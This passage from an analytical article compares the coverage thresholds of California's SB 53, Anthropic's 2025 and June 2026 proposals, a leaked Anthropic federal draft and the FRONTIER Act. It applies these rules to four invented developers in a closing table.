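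An exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because a law's paperwork cannot drive a start-up out of business if the law doesn't apply to it. The direct costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. That is true of nearly all start-ups, although the same article described Anthropic as a start-up. The Carnegie paper also shows that people outside the company reached a similar idea for their own reasons. Ball later joined the White House science office, in the same administration as Sacks.

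But an exemption for small companies doesn't show whether a rule favours Anthropic over other large ones. Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards in 2025, so a law requiring them would require less new work from it than from a large rival that had neither. In 2026 it disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to require outside evaluations every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The disagreement could reflect Anthropic's sincere concern for safety, its expectation that it would find compliance easier than its competitors would, or both.

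The exemption also does not apply to everything Anthropic asks for. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. Those measures could restrict cheap open-weight competitors of any size and raise costs for start-ups that build on their models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of opposing a ban while trying to prohibit everything that makes such models good. A revenue threshold in a transparency law does not address that complaint, though there may be sound security reasons for each measure.

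Motive is even harder to establish, because a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. It is more useful to ask who would bear the costs of a particular bill, and by October 2026 Sacks was arguing partly on those terms. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some ideas in the leaked draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November Sacks added that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic gives the same concern about fixed costs as its reason for exempting small developers. Whether the draft deserves the criticism depends on which of its duties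 apply below the $500 million revenue threshold.

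## How the thresholds changed in law and in Anthropic's later proposals

For about seven weeks in the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 used Anthropic's example of a $100 million revenue threshold. The version Governor Newsom signed on 29 September set the threshold at $500 million, which Anthropic later adopted.

### How a revenue test entered SB 53

When Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025, SB 53 had only a compute threshold. The 8 July version covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments that added a second requirement, annual gross revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had offered that figure as a rough illustration. The committee's staff analysis for the hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cited Anthropic's post and noted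 that the company had recently mentioned the amount.

The analysis presented the change as a response to the expert group Newsom had convened, which considered compute an imperfect test on its own. But a developer had to meet both requirements, so the amendment could only reduce the number of companies covered. It protected start-ups, as the committee intended, but did not cover dangerous models trained with less compute. It also went against the group's warning about tests based on the developer's characteristics.

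Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, after negotiations with the governor's office and other interested parties. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the threshold's increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not explain the choice of $500 million. At the hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said that start-ups should not have the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". This supports having a threshold, but it supports one of $100 million equally well.

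The September amendments also ended the complete exemption for smaller developers. A company with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the July amendments, but it had a few under the final bill. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million had their duties reduced from the full set to the lighter one.

### What SB 53 requires

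The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications, a point SB 1047 left open. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer", whatever their revenue.

A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any kind of business counts, so a laboratory with no sales would be large if it belonged to a car maker with more than $500 million in revenue. If the car maker funded the laboratory without controlling it, the car maker's revenue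 would not count. SB 53 has no research-spending test, so that laboratory would stay in the lighter tier however much it spent.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Wiener told the committee that smaller companies would have to disclose "basic high level safety details", but none of the required items is a risk assessment. The more substantial duty is to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report such a risk.

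Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law without risking that fine.

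The law requires California's Department of Technology to review all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders have difficulty checking a private company's revenue. The department can only make recommendations, so changing a threshold would take another act of the Legislature. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition by regulation, but not to cover developers with fewer resources.

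The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Anthropic's support for the state laws

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the revenue threshold rose. It approved of exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. It called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power the attorney general had just lost.

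Anthropic did not ask Wiener to restore the $100 million threshold. It had never presented that figure as firm, and there was little time to reopen a compromise. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

In December, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic restated its proposal for a national law. It still wanted to cover only the largest developers, now described as "established frontier developers building the most capable models", but gave no figures. Taken literally, "established" could exclude a new laboratory with a huge research budget, which is the kind of company a spending test is best suited to cover.

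The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. Later amendments replaced this with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, appears to be like both laws in having no revenue threshold for the basic category of "frontier developers". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* implies this by contrasting the three with a federal draft that added one.

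### The June 2026 formula

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 finally stated how to combine the tests. A developer is covered if it passes the compute test, at 10^25 FLOP, and has either more than $500 million in annual AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The framework would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but does not mention adjusting the research figure.

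The later wording resolves most of the ambiguities in the 2025 text. A laboratory with no sales and a $2 billion research budget is clearly covered if its models are large enough, because passing either financial test is sufficient. Only AI revenue and AI research spending count. The wording also drops capital spending and two of the five original tests, computing cost and evaluation performance.

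Anthropic did not explain why the revenue figure had risen fivefold. It said only that the financial thresholds were meant to capture "very large developers", and that it had based the scope on its current understanding of what training a dangerous model requires. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic took the $500 million figure from California's SB 53, since the framework also borrows that law's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's version is narrower for conglomerates, however, because SB 53 counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

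The compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, which fits the concern Anthropic had raised in its endorsement. It probably matters less than the financial tests, because any company that passes one of those can easily afford a 10^25 training run. Most such companies that train their own general-purpose models will therefore also exceed the compute threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicted that the formula would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. That list may be too short, because Amazon and Microsoft also train models and sell AI services on a very large scale.

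The duties are much heavier than those of July 2025. Besides publishing safety frameworks and system cards, covered developers would have to engage an independent evaluator, maintain a security programme and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The government would also need some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Amodei's reason for this change was that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on cybersecurity.

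Heavier duties could justify a higher revenue threshold, because a company earning $150 million would find outside evaluations and security testing harder to afford. Anthropic did not make that argument, and the argument would not explain why the research threshold stayed at $1 billion. The framework also has no lighter tier like SB 53's, so a developer that had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would have no duties if it had $499 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending.

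The framework would also require a government agency to review the threshold criteria at least once a year, but it does not specify whether the agency could change them itself. It notes that training dangerous models may come to require fewer FLOP, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Evaluation performance, which was one of the five tests in 2025, is now a possible later addition.

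### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

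Rijo describes the draft as having two tiers, a structure closer to SB 53's than to the June framework's. The lower tier covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Revenue matters only for the upper tier. A company that met the compute threshold but neither financial threshold would therefore be a frontier developer under the draft, whereas the June framework would have placed no duties on it.

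It is less clear whether the draft keeps the research-spending test. Rijo's summary mentions "a $500M revenue test" and no alternative, which suggests that Anthropic dropped the research test, but the spokesperson's statement suggests that Anthropic kept it. If revenue is the only test, a laboratory that spends billions on research before selling anything would stay in the lower tier, as it does in California.

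The main competing proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft's mandatory duties fell mainly on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's draft uses the same revenue figure for large developers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft also set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, while Anthropic's defines them by compute alone.

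This difference is relevant to David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks is right that the lower tier would grow as computing power became cheaper, because it has no revenue test. But according to Rijo's summary, the safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations would apply to "the biggest AI labs". If the lower tier's duties are as light as California's, the draft could cover many start-ups without burdening any of them much.

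The draft's other provisions drew more criticism. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly on blocking dangerous models and overriding state laws.

### Four invented developers

The table applies SB 53, Anthropic's July 2025 examples and its June 2026 formula to four invented companies. None has affiliates or large capital spending, and all their revenue comes from AI unless otherwise noted.

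| Developer | SB 53 | July 2025 examples | June 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $150 million revenue, $300 million research, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | No definite answer | Not covered |
| B: no revenue, $1.5 billion research, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter duties only | No definite answer, but probably covered | Covered |
| C: $2 billion revenue, of which $50 million from AI; $200 million AI research; 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | No definite answer | Not covered |
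| D: $80 million revenue, $150 million research, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, strong test results | Not covered | Probably exempt | Not covered |

The 2025 text does not make clear whether A would be covered. A's revenue is above the example threshold but its research spending is below the other, and the exemption's "either ... or" wording leaves open which one decides. Anthropic also did not say whether 3 × 10^25 FLOP would make a developer "frontier".

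The same ambiguity affects B, but Anthropic clearly wanted to cover the largest developers, and a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research is one of them. The later rules also differ most in how they treat B. The June formula would impose every duty on it, including outside evaluation, while SB 53 requires only the basic report, incident reporting and the other light duties.

Whether C is covered under the 2025 proposal depends on what counts as revenue. If only AI revenue counts, C is below both example thresholds and exempt. If total revenue counts, C is in the same position as A. California would count the full $2 billion, but SB 53 does not cover C because its model is too small. C would enter the upper tier as soon as it did a training run above 10^26 operations.

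D is below both example thresholds from 2025, though "on the order of $100 million" is loose enough that a legislature could have chosen $75 million and covered it. D's strong evaluation results might have made it a frontier developer in 2025, when evaluation performance was one of the five criteria, but it would still have been exempt. Those results have no effect under the other two rules. Even if Anthropic's formula later replaced the compute threshold with a capability threshold, D would still meet neither financial threshold.

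Under the leaked draft, A, B and C would be frontier developers, but D would not. A is the kind of company Sacks had in mind, since neither SB 53 nor the June formula covers it. B would move to the upper tier only if the research-spending test remains, and C would do so only if the draft counts total revenue, as California does.
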